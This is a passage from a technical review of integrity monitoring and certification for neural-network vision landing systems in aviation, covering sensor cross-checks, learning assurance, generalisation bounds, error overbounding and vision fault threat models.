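*Solution Separation based Integrity Monitor for Integrated GNSS IMU Camera Navigation*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, offers a compromise for autonomous vehicles. Its monitor applies solution separation only to the satellite and inertial measurements, while a separate neural network checks the raw images for camera faults. This keeps the list of fault hypotheses short. With 22 satellite and constellation faults there are 231 pairs, and adding four runway corners would raise that to 325. But the integrity case then depends on how often the second network misses a fault, which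 is as hard to establish as the fault rate of the first network.

Engineers can also use different sensors for lateral and vertical guidance. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility*, a study by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), considers air taxis that land on small pads. The largest prototype is 15 m across, and the smallest pad built for it would leave less than 4 m on each side. The provisional horizontal alert limits are therefore 3.9 to 8.2 m, compared with 40 m for Category I. The study rates vision as suitable for lateral guidance but only potentially useful for height, where GBAS or a barometer corrected from the ground would contribute more. Inertial sensors bridge gaps in the satellite signal but do not improve precision. Other sensors can therefore provide an air taxi's height, but the camera would still have to meet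 a lateral limit much tighter than an airliner's.

### Inputs that the sensors share

A cross-check depends much more than the parallel design on the sensors failing independently. The parallel design multiplies failure probabilities only for continuity, where the camera's failure probability is already as high as 8%. If one satellite outage in 100 also disabled the camera, the continuity risk would rise by only about 12%. In the localizer cross-check, by contrast, a common cause that defeated both systems on one landing in 100 million would add 10⁻⁸ to the risk, more than the 6×10⁻⁹ calculated for independent failures.

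The runway database is the most obvious shared input, but its effect depends on the type of error. If the database places the whole runway 30 m too far east, satellite guidance leads the aircraft 30 m east of the real runway while the camera still guides it correctly, so comparing the two would reveal the error. Without a comparison, the guidance would jump by 30 m when the system switched from one source to the other. If the crew or the flight computer has selected the wrong runway, the two sources may agree because both use the same wrong entry. A localizer beam is a better check on coordinates because it comes from antennas at the runway and uses no database.

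The inertial unit serves both solutions in the parallel design, so its failure could disable both at once. Smaller faults may be worse because they can stay hidden. While satellites correct the position, a 0.1° error in the unit's attitude has little effect on guidance. Once the camera solution relies on that attitude, the same error shifts the estimated position by several metres at 2 km. The fault would therefore appear just after the system had lost the satellite position that could have exposed it. Comparing the two solutions throughout the flight could reveal such a fault earlier.

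The satellite position can also influence what the camera finds. An article in Inside GNSS suggests using an external position to narrow the search for the runway in the image. At 2 km, with the long-lens camera used earlier, a parallel runway 300 m away would appear about 1,100 pixels from the correct one, so even a generous search window would exclude it. But if spoofed signals moved the satellite position sideways by 300 m, the window would centre on the wrong runway and the camera's estimate would match the false position. Searching the whole image would be safer, because the system would find both runways and could use the database to check whether the intended one is on the left or the right.

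In the method of Fu and colleagues, the visual measurements depend more directly on GPS. Errors of a few centimetres in the landmark survey produced distance errors of up to 4.7 m in their simulation, so they used the GPS position at the start of the approach to calibrate the camera. This reduced the average error to below 1 m but copied any GPS error at that moment into the visual measurements. Their calculation allows for the extra uncertainty but treats the visual and satellite errors as uncorrelated. Satellite errors change slowly and the simulated approach lasts only 60 seconds, so much of the same error would probably remain in both. The two sources would then agree more closely than they should, and the protection level would be too small.

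### After the satellites are lost

Once the switch has operated, the camera, inertial unit and altimeter have to meet the Category I limits alone. How much the camera must contribute depends on when the satellite outage began. An error of 0.1 m/s in the inertial velocity adds only 1.5 m in 15 seconds, so inertial guidance might be enough without a camera if the outage begins just before the decision height. If it begins at the start of the final approach, about 13 km out, the same velocity error adds nearly 20 m over three minutes, and the camera has to remove most of it.

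*Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025), also from Safran and ENAC, supports this distinction. With an inertial unit that drifts about 0.01° per hour, the system consistently met the Category I accuracy limits if satellite navigation remained available until the final approach segment. After longer outages, the camera reduced the drift but did not always bring the errors within the limits. These results concern accuracy, not integrity.

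Jamming can also begin long before the approach. A drift of 0.01° per hour can put the inertial position off by roughly a kilometre after an hour, which is too much to tell one parallel runway from another. Another radio aid could correct this error. In *A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing*, Öman Lundin, Kraïem and colleagues (2026) added distance measuring equipment (DME), ground stations that reply to a radio pulse so that the aircraft can calculate its distance from the reply time. From flight data, they estimated the noise in these distances at about 18 m, not counting slowly changing biases and occasional larger errors from reflections. They used one filter to combine two such distances with inertial data, barometric height and up to four runway corners located by a neural network.

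In six simulated landings on the parallel runways at Toulouse, the errors stayed below 2 m for the localizer deviation and 1 m for the glide path. But between 15 and 6 km from the runway, the network often detected the wrong runway or misidentified other features as one. The aircraft began following the computed localizer and glide path at 10 km, while detections were still unreliable. On one landing, the network detected the parallel runway with high confidence, and the filter accepted its corners as those of the intended runway. The redundant sensors did not prevent this, even though the radio distances should have been accurate enough to reveal the error. A fused system therefore needs to check each detected runway against the other sensors before it uses the corners.

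## The view that a network is assured by its development process

The methods described so far all need a figure for how often the network goes badly wrong, and nobody has a trustworthy one. Regulators approve other airborne software, such as the code in an autopilot, without such a figure. They require the manufacturer to carry out prescribed development activities, which are more demanding when a failure would have worse consequences. On this view, a neural network is software like any other and should be approved in the same way.

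The argument has force. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and an input that triggers a failure will trigger it again. A trained network behaves the same way because the same image always produces the same output, so a misplaced runway corner is a design error that certain images expose. Testing also cannot measure a failure rate as low as one in a billion, so the industry turned to controlling development instead. The results have been good. According to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, fatal accident rates come within one or two orders of magnitude of the target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour.

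### How severity sets the target and the level

Safety engineers list the functions of each system and ask what would happen if a function stopped or gave a wrong output. The severity of the outcome determines how improbable the failure must be and which assurance level the software receives. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce the usual scale:

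| Severity of the failure | Probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ | B |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ | C |
| Minor | above 10⁻⁵ | D |

The probability applies to the system's function as a whole. Its calculation includes failure rates for hardware components but none for software. Instead, DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, specifies activities for each level, such as reviews, tests and records that link each requirement to the code that implements it.

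The level depends on how the aircraft uses the output. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, analysed one vision system for two uses. If the system advises a pilot in clear daylight, undetected wrong guidance is only a major failure, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the path, so the guidance function is Level C. If the same system steers an aircraft without a pilot, wrong guidance could fly the aircraft into the ground, so the function is Level A.

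### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight control software, adapted this kind of process to machine learning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the result. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through verification. Their W-shaped process adds a second V for the training:

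1. Derive requirements for the data from the requirements for the component.
2. Collect and label separate training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the candidate network designs and error measures.
4. Train the networks and use the validation set to choose between them.
5. Evaluate the chosen network on the test set and study its failures.
6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
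7. Check independently that the data matched the requirements and that the developers used it correctly.

The data thus take over part of the role of source code. Balduzzi and colleagues required their network to identify runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away (about 560 m to 3.7 km), on glide slopes of 2.5° to 8°, in images within stated limits of brightness, contrast and sharpness. An engineer can count the images that represent such a requirement, even though nobody can find the network parameters that implement it.

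For the aircraft's position, the researchers divided the permitted range into 1,000 cells and found images in about 700 of them. Many of the empty cells covered positions that were dangerous to fly, such as steep approaches far to one side. This is a minimal check, because a single image is enough to fill a cell. Balduzzi and colleagues also want the data to match how often each condition occurs in service. They acknowledge that a list of parameters can miss features of the surroundings that are hard to describe.

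### What generalisation bounds yield

Learning assurance is meant to support a mathematical guarantee called a **generalisation bound**. If new images come from the same distribution as the development images, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on the new images exceeds that on the development images by less than ε.

Classical bounds have to hold for every network that the training could have produced, so ε grows with the number of possibilities. Each network in Daedalean's runway-geometry component has about 2.25 million parameters. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, there are 2^72,000,000 possible networks. For the fraction of images on which the network fails, the simplest bound with n independent images is approximately

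ε = √(72,000,000 × ln 2 / 2n).

With 200,000 images, ε is about 11, so the bound is uninformative because a fraction cannot exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 250 billion images. More recent bounds use the fact that a trained network can often be compressed, but they remain weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5% on a standard image-recognition benchmark where the measured accuracy was 65%.

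They recommend evaluating the finished network on fresh images instead, which avoids the penalty for networks that training did not produce. They calculate that a million test images would determine the average error to within 0.03 times the network's stated standard deviation, with a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

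This bound is informative, but it is much weaker evidence of integrity than it appears. The million images were hypothetical, and the calculation used errors from the validation set after the researchers excluded one runway because its errors were biased. Errors in successive images also stayed correlated for about three seconds, or roughly 20 images, so 46 hours would contain only about 50,000 independent samples and the margin would grow from 0.03 to 0.13. Most importantly, the bound covers the average error and its spread but not the very large errors, where the researchers' plots depart most from a Gaussian.

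### The FAA and Daedalean flight tests

The system in the 2021 study gives guidance in daylight and good visibility. One network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image. Four other networks, trained separately, each examine a small crop around the runway and estimate six numbers that describe its outline, such as the angle between its edges. The designers did not rely on the runway's four corners alone, because trees can hide them and a small corner error can cause a large height error. Conventional software combines the six numbers with the runway's width from a database to calculate the pose, and a Kalman filter smooths the result.

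For development, the team labelled over 200,000 real images from 14 airports and added 30,000 synthetic ones. They did not collect the test set that the W-shaped process requires, because the system was still being designed. The table gives example validation errors for one of the six numbers, the distance in the image between the runway's threshold and the point where its edges would meet.

| Validation images | Median error | 95th percentile | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
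|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training approaches | 1.6 px | 18 px | 76% |
| New approaches in Florida | 1.8 px | 13 px | 63% |
| New approaches at Brno | 5.8 px | 52 px | 28% |
| Runways absent from the training set | 17 px | 313 px | 27% |

The last column would be 68% for a well-calibrated Gaussian. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was ten times larger and the network's uncertainty estimates were far too low. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways.

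On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried the system on two flights in Florida with FAA observers. The study's summary lists 18 approaches, but its appendix charts 20. On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3° of GPS most of the way. At the point where the guidance was due to end, 0.3° corresponds to about 8 m of height, and the GPS reference had an assumed uncertainty of 10 m. The flights therefore could not show whether the system met the 4 to 6 m vertical accuracy required for Category I.

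The failures were more informative:

- On two approaches, the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The monitor for unfamiliar images was switched off because it was unfinished. The researchers say that the later version recognises such cases and withholds guidance.
- With several runways in view, the system sometimes failed to lock on to the intended one, but it recognised the problem and gave no guidance.
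- In sharp manoeuvres it briefly lost the runway, because the test computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.
- A wrong runway width in the database made the height and distance wrong but left the approach angles correct.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well, that they understood the failures, and that the process provides all the elements for a complete safety assessment. They also say that their data were incomplete and that performance on unseen runways needed more work. The process exposed that weakness before anyone relied on the system, as a development process should, but it did not produce an estimate of how often a corrected version would still mislead a pilot.

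### Overarching Properties and the new standards

Another approach relies on an argument about the product instead of a fixed list of activities. The FAA and NASA are considering three "Overarching Properties" as the basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. **Intent** means that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs. **Correctness** means that the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. **Innocuity** means that anything in the product that goes beyond the specification causes no unacceptable harm.

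In the FAA-sponsored study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply these properties to a hypothetical system that uses three cameras and neural networks to align the aircraft with the centre line after touchdown. They assume the system is Level A, whereas their earlier example was Level D. Their safety arguments connect the network's training data, accuracy and robustness to hazards for the whole aircraft. They consider the results a strong foundation but say the approach needs further work to be robust and practical. The study is not FAA policy. Innocuity seems the hardest property to establish for a network, because nobody can separate the parameters that serve the specification from those that do something else.

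EASA issued its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist a human. The second issue, from 2024, also covers systems that collaborate with one. It is built around the W-shaped process, and Valentin and colleagues still worked from it in their 2026 study. EASA wrote the guidance to prepare for formal rules, so following it does not amount to approval. The accompanying industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, comes from a joint committee of two aerospace standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it to be published by the end of 2022. Such a process standard can specify what an applicant must do and what evidence they must provide, but it cannot establish how often a particular network will be wrong.

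### Evidence from inside the network

In its guidance, EASA also asks for evidence about how a system represents the situation internally. A network might score well in tests by relying on something irrelevant, such as the colours of one flight simulator, and then fail elsewhere. Balduzzi and colleagues checked for this by blurring parts of the image. Blurring the runway usually increased the error far more than blurring the background, although the network also relied somewhat on the horizon.

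Valentin and colleagues trained a network on *LARD 2.0* to locate the four runway corners, then examined its internal values with **mechanistic interpretability**, which tries to identify the features that a network computes. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Its final step has only about 1,500 parameters, so it must do nearly all the computation needed to find the corners when it produces those descriptions. The researchers then used an algorithm to approximate each description as a combination of at most eight patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary of 512.

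The researchers classed an atom as "contentful" if it was active about equally often in images from four sources, and as "stylistic" if it was active mainly in images from some of them. Contentful atoms often responded to threshold markings, runway edges or the horizon. These atoms accounted for 82% of the final step's reliance, measured by combining an atom's influence on the output with its average strength.

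This figure may not provide much assurance. A second network, trained without the first one's general-purpose pretraining, had a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first, but its score of 80% was statistically indistinguishable from the first network's. Part of the score may also result from the method itself, because an atom that is active almost everywhere is necessarily active at similar rates in all four sources, and its frequency also increases its share of the total. Valentin and colleagues add that if all the sources share a feature such as clear skies, as they do in LARD 2.0, atoms that respond to it will wrongly count as contentful.

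They also built a monitor that checks whether an image activates the atoms that normally accompany a usable runway. Given one image containing the runway and one crop that excluded all four of its corners, the monitor would rank them correctly 96% of the time using 34 atoms. The monitor could catch a missing runway, but a parallel runway would presumably activate the same atoms. The researchers had to paint a coloured square in the corner of the image to tell the network which of several parallel runways to locate.

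### Where the failure rate belongs

The main objection to relying on process is that the rules assume traceable software, in which an engineer can follow a requirement to particular lines of code and check that they implement it. Durand and colleagues explain that a network cannot be traced this way because training sets millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to a requirement, and the intermediate results often have no clear meaning. Tracing requirements to the data shows only that the network had the opportunity to learn something, not that it did. A team could complete every activity correctly and still produce a network that gives wrong positions at an unknown rate.

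Durand and colleagues reply that this rate belongs in the system safety assessment. The developer follows the process for the assigned level and separately calculates the network's probability of failure over its operating domain. The assessment then combines that probability with the effects of the monitors and other equipment around the network. In their illustrative figures, failing to detect the runway is a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach, and an erroneous latitude is a hazardous one, with a limit of 10⁻⁷.

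This division is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that a network needs no failure probability. Aviation already treats satellite receivers similarly, with an assurance level for the software and numerical limits on the measurement errors. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves compare the network to a sensor with a noisy output. The code that runs the network can reasonably be approved by process alone, but the trained parameters determine how accurately the system measures position, and that accuracy must be quantified.

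The system around the network can make those numbers easier to meet. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate the probability that their system would lose track of a runway within five minutes if the detector missed it in 10% of images. The probability is 0.016 if tracking ends after five consecutive misses, and 1.6×10⁻⁷ if it ends after ten. But they assume that the misses are independent, and ten images span only 1.7 seconds. In the same study, the errors of the networks that measure the runway's outline stayed correlated for about three seconds. If the detector's misses cluster in the same way, ten in a row would be far more common than calculated.

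## Whether neural position errors can be overbounded

Even when a network has been approved through its development process, engineers still need to know how often its position errors are large. Nobody can specify the true distribution of those errors, so navigation engineers replace it with a simpler, deliberately pessimistic one called an overbound. Protection levels for satellite navigation, and those proposed for runway corners, are the standard deviation of an overbound multiplied by a factor such as 5.33. If the overbound is too optimistic, the protection level is too small, and nothing on the aircraft reveals this.

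### What an overbound has to guarantee

A position error is a sum of measurement errors, each weighted according to the geometry, so an overbound must stay pessimistic after the errors are added. Assigning plenty of probability to large measurement errors is not enough. Rife, Walter and Blanch (2004), in *Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions*, explain that large position errors come from the whole range of measurement errors, not only from their tails.

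Suppose a measurement is always wrong by 3 m, high or low with equal probability. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m bounds the tail of this error beyond 4 m, because the real error never gets that far. But if we add two independent errors of this kind, the sum is wrong by 6 m half the time. Under the Gaussian model, the probability of an error that large is about 1 in 45,000.

Bruce DeCleene published the first rule that avoids this problem in 2000. Let Gₐ(x) be the probability that the actual error is at most x, and Gₒ(x) the same probability for the overbound. The rule requires

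Gₒ(x) ≥ Gₐ(x) wherever Gₐ(x) < ½

Gₒ(x) ≤ Gₐ(x) wherever Gₐ(x) ≥ ½

The overbound must have at least as much probability beyond any given distance from the centre as the actual distribution does. The 1 m Gaussian fails because it puts only 0.1% of errors at −3 m or below, where half of the actual errors are.

The rule also holds for a sum of errors if the errors are independent and both distributions are symmetric about zero with a single peak. Symmetry matters because lopsided errors accumulate. For example, an error could be zero half of the time and otherwise follow the positive half of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. It satisfies both inequalities, but its average is 0.4 m, so twenty of them add up to 8 m on average. For a risk of 10⁻⁷, the Gaussian calculation gives a bound of 23.8 m on the sum, but the real risk of exceeding that bound is about 5×10⁻⁷.

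### Bounds for biased and lopsided errors

Proving that real errors meet DeCleene's conditions is difficult, according to Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* One alternative is paired bounding, which uses a separate distribution on each side:

G_L(x) ≥ Gₐ(x) ≥ G_R(x) for every x

Engineers usually choose two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, centred at −b and +b. The errors must be independent but can have any shape. The protection level becomes

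PL = Σ|sᵢ|bᵢ + K√(Σsᵢ²σᵢ²),

where sᵢ is the weight of measurement i and K is the Gaussian multiplier. Random errors partly cancel in this formula, but biases add in full. Averaging four equally good measurements halves the random term and leaves the bias term unchanged.

Paired Gaussian bounds work poorly for distributions with heavy tails. The right-hand Gaussian needs a heavier right tail than the real distribution but a lighter left one, which may require shifting it a long way. Rife and colleagues relax the constraint by letting the total probability of the bounding function slightly exceed 1. An excess of 0.25% for each of 20 measurements uses only about 5% of the integrity budget.

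Even with that relaxation, Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, needed biases much larger than the typical error to bound the errors in five days of satellite ranges recorded at a French reference station. After they divided each error by its standard deviation in the receiver standard, the median absolute error was 0.23 for GPS and 0.16 for Galileo, the European constellation. The paired bounds required biases of 4.9 for GPS and 1.6 for Galileo.

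In *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, Blanch, Liu and Walter (2021) reduce this bias with a two-step method. They first find a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of any shape that bounds the errors on one side, then bound that distribution with a Gaussian using DeCleene's rule. They repeat both steps for the other side. On the French data, this cut the bias to 1.6 for GPS and 0.2 for Galileo. Accepting a larger bias to get a smaller σ is rarely worthwhile. For the six GPS satellites they plotted, one extra unit of bias lowered σ by only about a quarter of a unit.

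Maliet and colleagues propose a simpler method that keeps DeCleene's inequalities, drops the requirements for symmetry and a single peak, and multiplies the protection level by a factor from a table. At a risk of 10⁻⁷, the factor is at most 1.14 for ten errors and 1.45 for forty. If keypoint errors were independent with a median of zero, an irregular distribution would add at most 14% to the protection level for four runway corners, which have eight pixel coordinates, and at most 45% for twenty keypoints, which have forty. These increases are tolerable, so the shape of the distribution is not the main obstacle for a camera.

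### A Gaussian that fits 99% of errors

The tail of the error distribution is a more serious problem. Suppose a vision system's height error has a standard deviation of 1.5 m on 99% of approaches and 5 m on the other 1%, perhaps because low sun washes out the runway markings. A developer unaware of the two groups fits a single Gaussian to all the errors and gets a standard deviation of 1.57 m.

| Height error larger than | Probability under the fitted Gaussian | Actual probability |
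|---|---|---|
| 3.1 m | 5% | 4.5% |
| 4.1 m | 1% | 1.1% |
| 5.2 m | 0.1% | 0.36% |
| 8.4 m | 10⁻⁷ | 9×10⁻⁴ |

The fit looks excellent up to the 99% level, but at the calculated protection level of 8.4 m, the actual risk is about 9,000 times the intended risk. A test of 1,000 approaches might not expose this, because there is a 39% chance that none would have an error that large.

A Gaussian that bounds these errors down to a probability of 10⁻⁷ needs a standard deviation of 4.1 m. The resulting protection level is 22 m, which exceeds the strictest Category I alert limit of 10 m but is within the loosest of 35 m. The developer could instead bound only the ordinary approaches, which gives a protection level of 8 m, and use a monitor to detect the bad 1%. About 4.6% of the bad approaches have an error above 10 m, so to keep the risk at 10⁻⁷ the monitor could miss at most one bad approach in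 about 4,500. Both methods require the developer to know that the bad group exists.

### How satellite errors earn their bounds

Satellite errors do not follow Gaussians either. Maliet and colleagues point out that a Gaussian's tail is so light that it eventually drops below the tail of the real distribution. In practice, engineers require the overbounding inequalities to hold only out to a chosen probability. For ARAIM, the fault-free error model must be valid 99.999% of the time, according to *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation*. The fault hypotheses cover rarer errors.

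The data extend about as far as that limit. Blanch and colleagues used 12 years of GPS orbit and clock errors, sampled every 15 minutes and calculated for 200 places on Earth. Each satellite and place therefore has about 420,000 samples, of which about four would lie beyond the 99.999% point. Successive samples are correlated, so there are fewer independent samples than the count suggests. The researchers also say they treat the sample as if it were the true distribution.

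The satellite error bounds are credible because they have support beyond the record of past errors. Orbit and clock errors have a limited number of physical causes, and the receiver measures a signal whose exact structure is known. Providers also inflate the standard deviations they broadcast, and their ground stations would detect a change in a satellite's errors. A neural network that estimates position relative to a runway currently has no equivalent of those stations.

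### Measured errors in keypoints and landmarks

| Errors | Sample | Smallest tail probability examined |
|---|---|---|
| GPS orbits and clocks (Blanch and colleagues) | about 420,000 per satellite and place | about 2×10⁻⁶ |
| Runway corners in synthetic images (Valentin and colleagues) | 1,261 images | 8×10⁻⁴ at best |
| Runway corners in real images (Klushyn and colleagues) | part of a dataset of over a million images | 10⁻² |
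| Position of a car (Gupta and Gao) | one drive through Karlsruhe | 10⁻² |

None of these samples reaches the Category I figure of 2×10⁻⁷. The runway results are even farther from it than they appear in the table, because their samples are images or keypoints rather than approaches.

Valentin and colleagues justify their Gaussian model with the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent effects tends towards a Gaussian. They list camera noise, pixel rounding, lighting and model approximation among the effects. On their validation images, the residual statistic closely followed the distribution expected under the Gaussian model, which supports the model for ordinary errors. But convergence is slowest in the tails, and the theorem does not cover errors with one large cause, such as when a network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close.

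Heavy tails are also hard to remove by training. Klushyn and colleagues fine-tuned a network on photographs of people with a loss designed to make its keypoint errors more Gaussian. The errors moved closer to a Gaussian in the centre of the distribution but still deviated at the extremes, and the network's average precision fell from 0.593 to 0.585. Their usual coverage measure leaves out the last 1% at each end because estimates there are too noisy.

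The Student-t distribution, which they found fits such errors much better, does not solve the problem of extrapolation, because its tail depends on its degrees of freedom. For a keypoint with two coordinates, the region containing 99% of errors ends at 4.0 standard deviations with five degrees of freedom and at 3.5 with ten, a difference that is easy to miss in a modest sample. If the probability of an error outside the region must be only 10⁻⁷, the region ends at 43 standard deviations with five degrees of freedom and at 14 with ten, compared with 5.7 for a Gaussian.

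The most relevant error model for visual landmarks outside aviation is in *Feature Error Model for Integrity of Pattern-based Visual Positioning* (Zhu, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019). It predicts the location error of a chessboard-like corner from the brightness pattern around it. *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, a 2022 review with two of the same authors, says the model performs well on such corners and gives conservative predictions, but that other kinds of feature still lack a proper model. A runway corner, where pavement meets grass, is not a chessboard crossing, and a neural network uses much more of the image than the few pixels around the corner.

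### Bias and changing error size

The 2022 review describes bias as ubiquitous in feature detection. In its example, a standard corner detector picks out the 20 strongest features in a photograph of a chessboard. It visibly misplaces about half of the chessboard corners, and repeating the detection hardly changes the errors, so averaging would not remove them.

A runway network's bias may depend on the airport. Suppose the random error at each corner has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, and the bias varies from runway to runway with the same standard deviation. Pooled over all runways, the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.71 pixels, and the 10⁻⁷ bound is 3.8 pixels. About one runway in 370 has a bias of more than 1.5 pixels. At a runway with a bias of 1.5 pixels, the risk on every landing is 28 times the intended 10⁻⁷, even though the pooled data would look well calibrated.

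A paired bound with a bias of 1.5 pixels would cover that runway and raise the bound only to 4.2 pixels. Bias is therefore manageable if someone can establish its largest value at any permitted runway. That could be hard, because in the FAA and Daedalean study the median error for one measurement was ten times larger on runways absent from the training set.

The size of the random error also varies. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* notes that corners in shadow, in good light and next to an overexposed area have different error distributions even within one image, and argues against using a single distribution for the whole image. The usual remedy is to divide each error by its predicted standard deviation and overbound the ratio. Satellite engineers do this too, using accuracy figures from the satellite operator or the receiver standard. A keypoint network predicts the standard deviation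 of its own errors, and in the fog at Charlotte, that prediction did not consistently increase when the network failed.

### Correlation between keypoints and between images

All the bounds described so far require independent errors. Valentin et al. and Klushyn et al. both treat errors in different keypoints as uncorrelated when they calculate the aircraft's position. According to the review, this assumption may not hold, because overexposure moves the apparent edges of everything near the bright area and motion blur can shift a whole set of corners by a similar amount. Either effect might barely change the residual.

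If the errors of four keypoints each have a standard deviation of 1 pixel and are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is 0.79 pixels. For twenty keypoints, the standard deviation is 0.22 pixels if the errors are independent and 0.72 with the same correlation, so most of the expected benefit of the extra keypoints disappears. A designer could assume the worst and add the errors in full, as is done for biases. Another option is to overbound the final position error, which already includes any correlation. The designer could then no longer use the geometry to convert pixel errors into metres for each new situation, and would need separate data for each distance and runway shape.

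Correlation between images is more dangerous because a filter can treat correlated errors as independent and understate its uncertainty. *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk* explains that guaranteed overbounding depends on independent noise. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a position calculated from one set of satellite ranges, but a Kalman filter combines measurements over time. Errors in the FAA and Daedalean study stayed correlated over roughly 20 images. If 20 such errors were identical and a filter treated them as independent, its stated standard deviation would be 4.5 times too small. A bound of 5.33 stated standard deviations would then equal only 1.2 true standard deviations, which a Gaussian error exceeds 23% of the time.

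*Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* develops two ways to bound a satellite navigation error using estimates of its correlation over time. Similar methods might work for a camera, but one correlation time would not be enough, because sensor noise changes with every image while a worn marking can cause the same error throughout the approach. The filter would have to treat the persistent error as a bias.

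### Newer bounds for heavy tails

Recent work on satellite errors replaces the Gaussian with distributions that fit heavy tails more closely. *Principal Gaussian Overbound* builds its bound from a mixture of Gaussians, and *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) combines a Gaussian with the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. A closer fit gives smaller protection levels, which improves availability. In the earlier example with two groups of approaches, a mixture would describe the errors exactly.

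*CAREER High Integrity Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a protection level calculated from a Gaussian mixture fitted to a network's position errors on camera images of roads. A fitted mixture may not be an overbound, because an overbound must be conservative about errors that the sample does not contain. A more flexible curve follows the sample more closely but adds no information about those errors. Flexible bounds can also be sensitive to outliers. Rife and colleagues list this as the major drawback of their preferred method, and one image of the wrong runway would produce an extreme outlier.

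### Narrow conditions or no stable distribution

Researchers disagree about whether neural position errors can be overbounded. The RAIM-style work on runway corners assumes that errors have a bounded distribution in ordinary conditions and treats all other errors as faults, as ARAIM does. The errors on Airbus's landing images fit a Gaussian well, which gives this assumption some support, and narrowing the operating domain should make errors more regular.

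*Integrity of Visual Navigation* takes the opposite position, arguing that each measurement may have its own error distribution and that engineers cannot simply apply satellite methods to cameras. The paper favors a feature detector whose location error can be derived analytically from image brightness, even if the detector is somewhat less accurate. Its framework leaves out networks that output a pose directly, because no tool can guarantee the result. It counts networks that locate features as feature-based, so a keypoint network is not excluded in principle.

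An error distribution that changes with conditions can still be overbounded if the designer can find the worst permitted case, because under DeCleene's rule a wide Gaussian bounds every narrower one centred on zero. For example, if the ratio of actual to predicted error had a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.3 in all permitted conditions, and was otherwise well behaved, a value of 1.3 would cover them all. Bounding errors within narrow conditions therefore seems the better approach, but the system must then recognise when an image falls outside those conditions, and the network's stated uncertainty can't be trusted to do that.

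Repeated approaches to many runways, in different seasons and light, could settle the question if an independent system recorded the true position. Researchers would fit the bound on data from some airports and months and check it on data from others. A stable bound would be plausible if the inflation needed to cover new airports soon levelled off, but the sceptics would be right if it kept rising with each new airport or season. The same recordings would show how strongly errors are correlated between corners and between images. Airbus's landing sequences, which come with differential GPS positions, could already provide a first estimate.

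The amount of data needed depends on how often the bound must hold, with the remaining cases treated as faults for the monitor to detect. About 3,000 independent approaches without a violation would support, with 95% confidence, a bound that holds 99.9% of the time. To keep the total risk below 10⁻⁷, the monitor could then miss at most one in 10,000 of the remaining cases. A bound that holds 99.999% of the time, as in ARAIM, would allow the monitor to miss one in 100 but would require about 300,000 approaches without a violation.

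## What counts as a vision fault, and how often it occurs

An overbound covers ordinary errors, and a monitor handles the rest. To design the monitor, engineers need a **threat model**, a list of possible faults with the size, duration and prior probability of each. The entry for a GPS satellite might be a range error of any size, lasting about an hour, with a probability of 10⁻⁵ at any given moment. As in RAIM, the integrity figure covers only the listed faults and a small allowance for all others, so it is invalid if an unlisted fault turns out to be common.

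The German Aerospace Center's air taxi study, *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility*, calls a threat model essential and draws fault trees for several sensors. It uses a typical figure of 15,000 hours between failures for the weather instruments that correct the barometer, but gives only a preliminary breakdown of camera faults. It leaves their probabilities to later work because the frequency and size of vision faults depend heavily on the scene, the camera and the algorithm.

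### Faults at each stage of processing

*Integrity of Visual Navigation* divides visual positioning into four stages. The camera records image intensity, a detector locates features, software associates each feature with a point on the map, and a solver computes the pose. Faults can arise at any stage. The satellite fault model adds a bias to some measurements, which describes errors in feature location but not faults at the other stages. An association fault, for example, pairs accurate pixel coordinates with the wrong map points.

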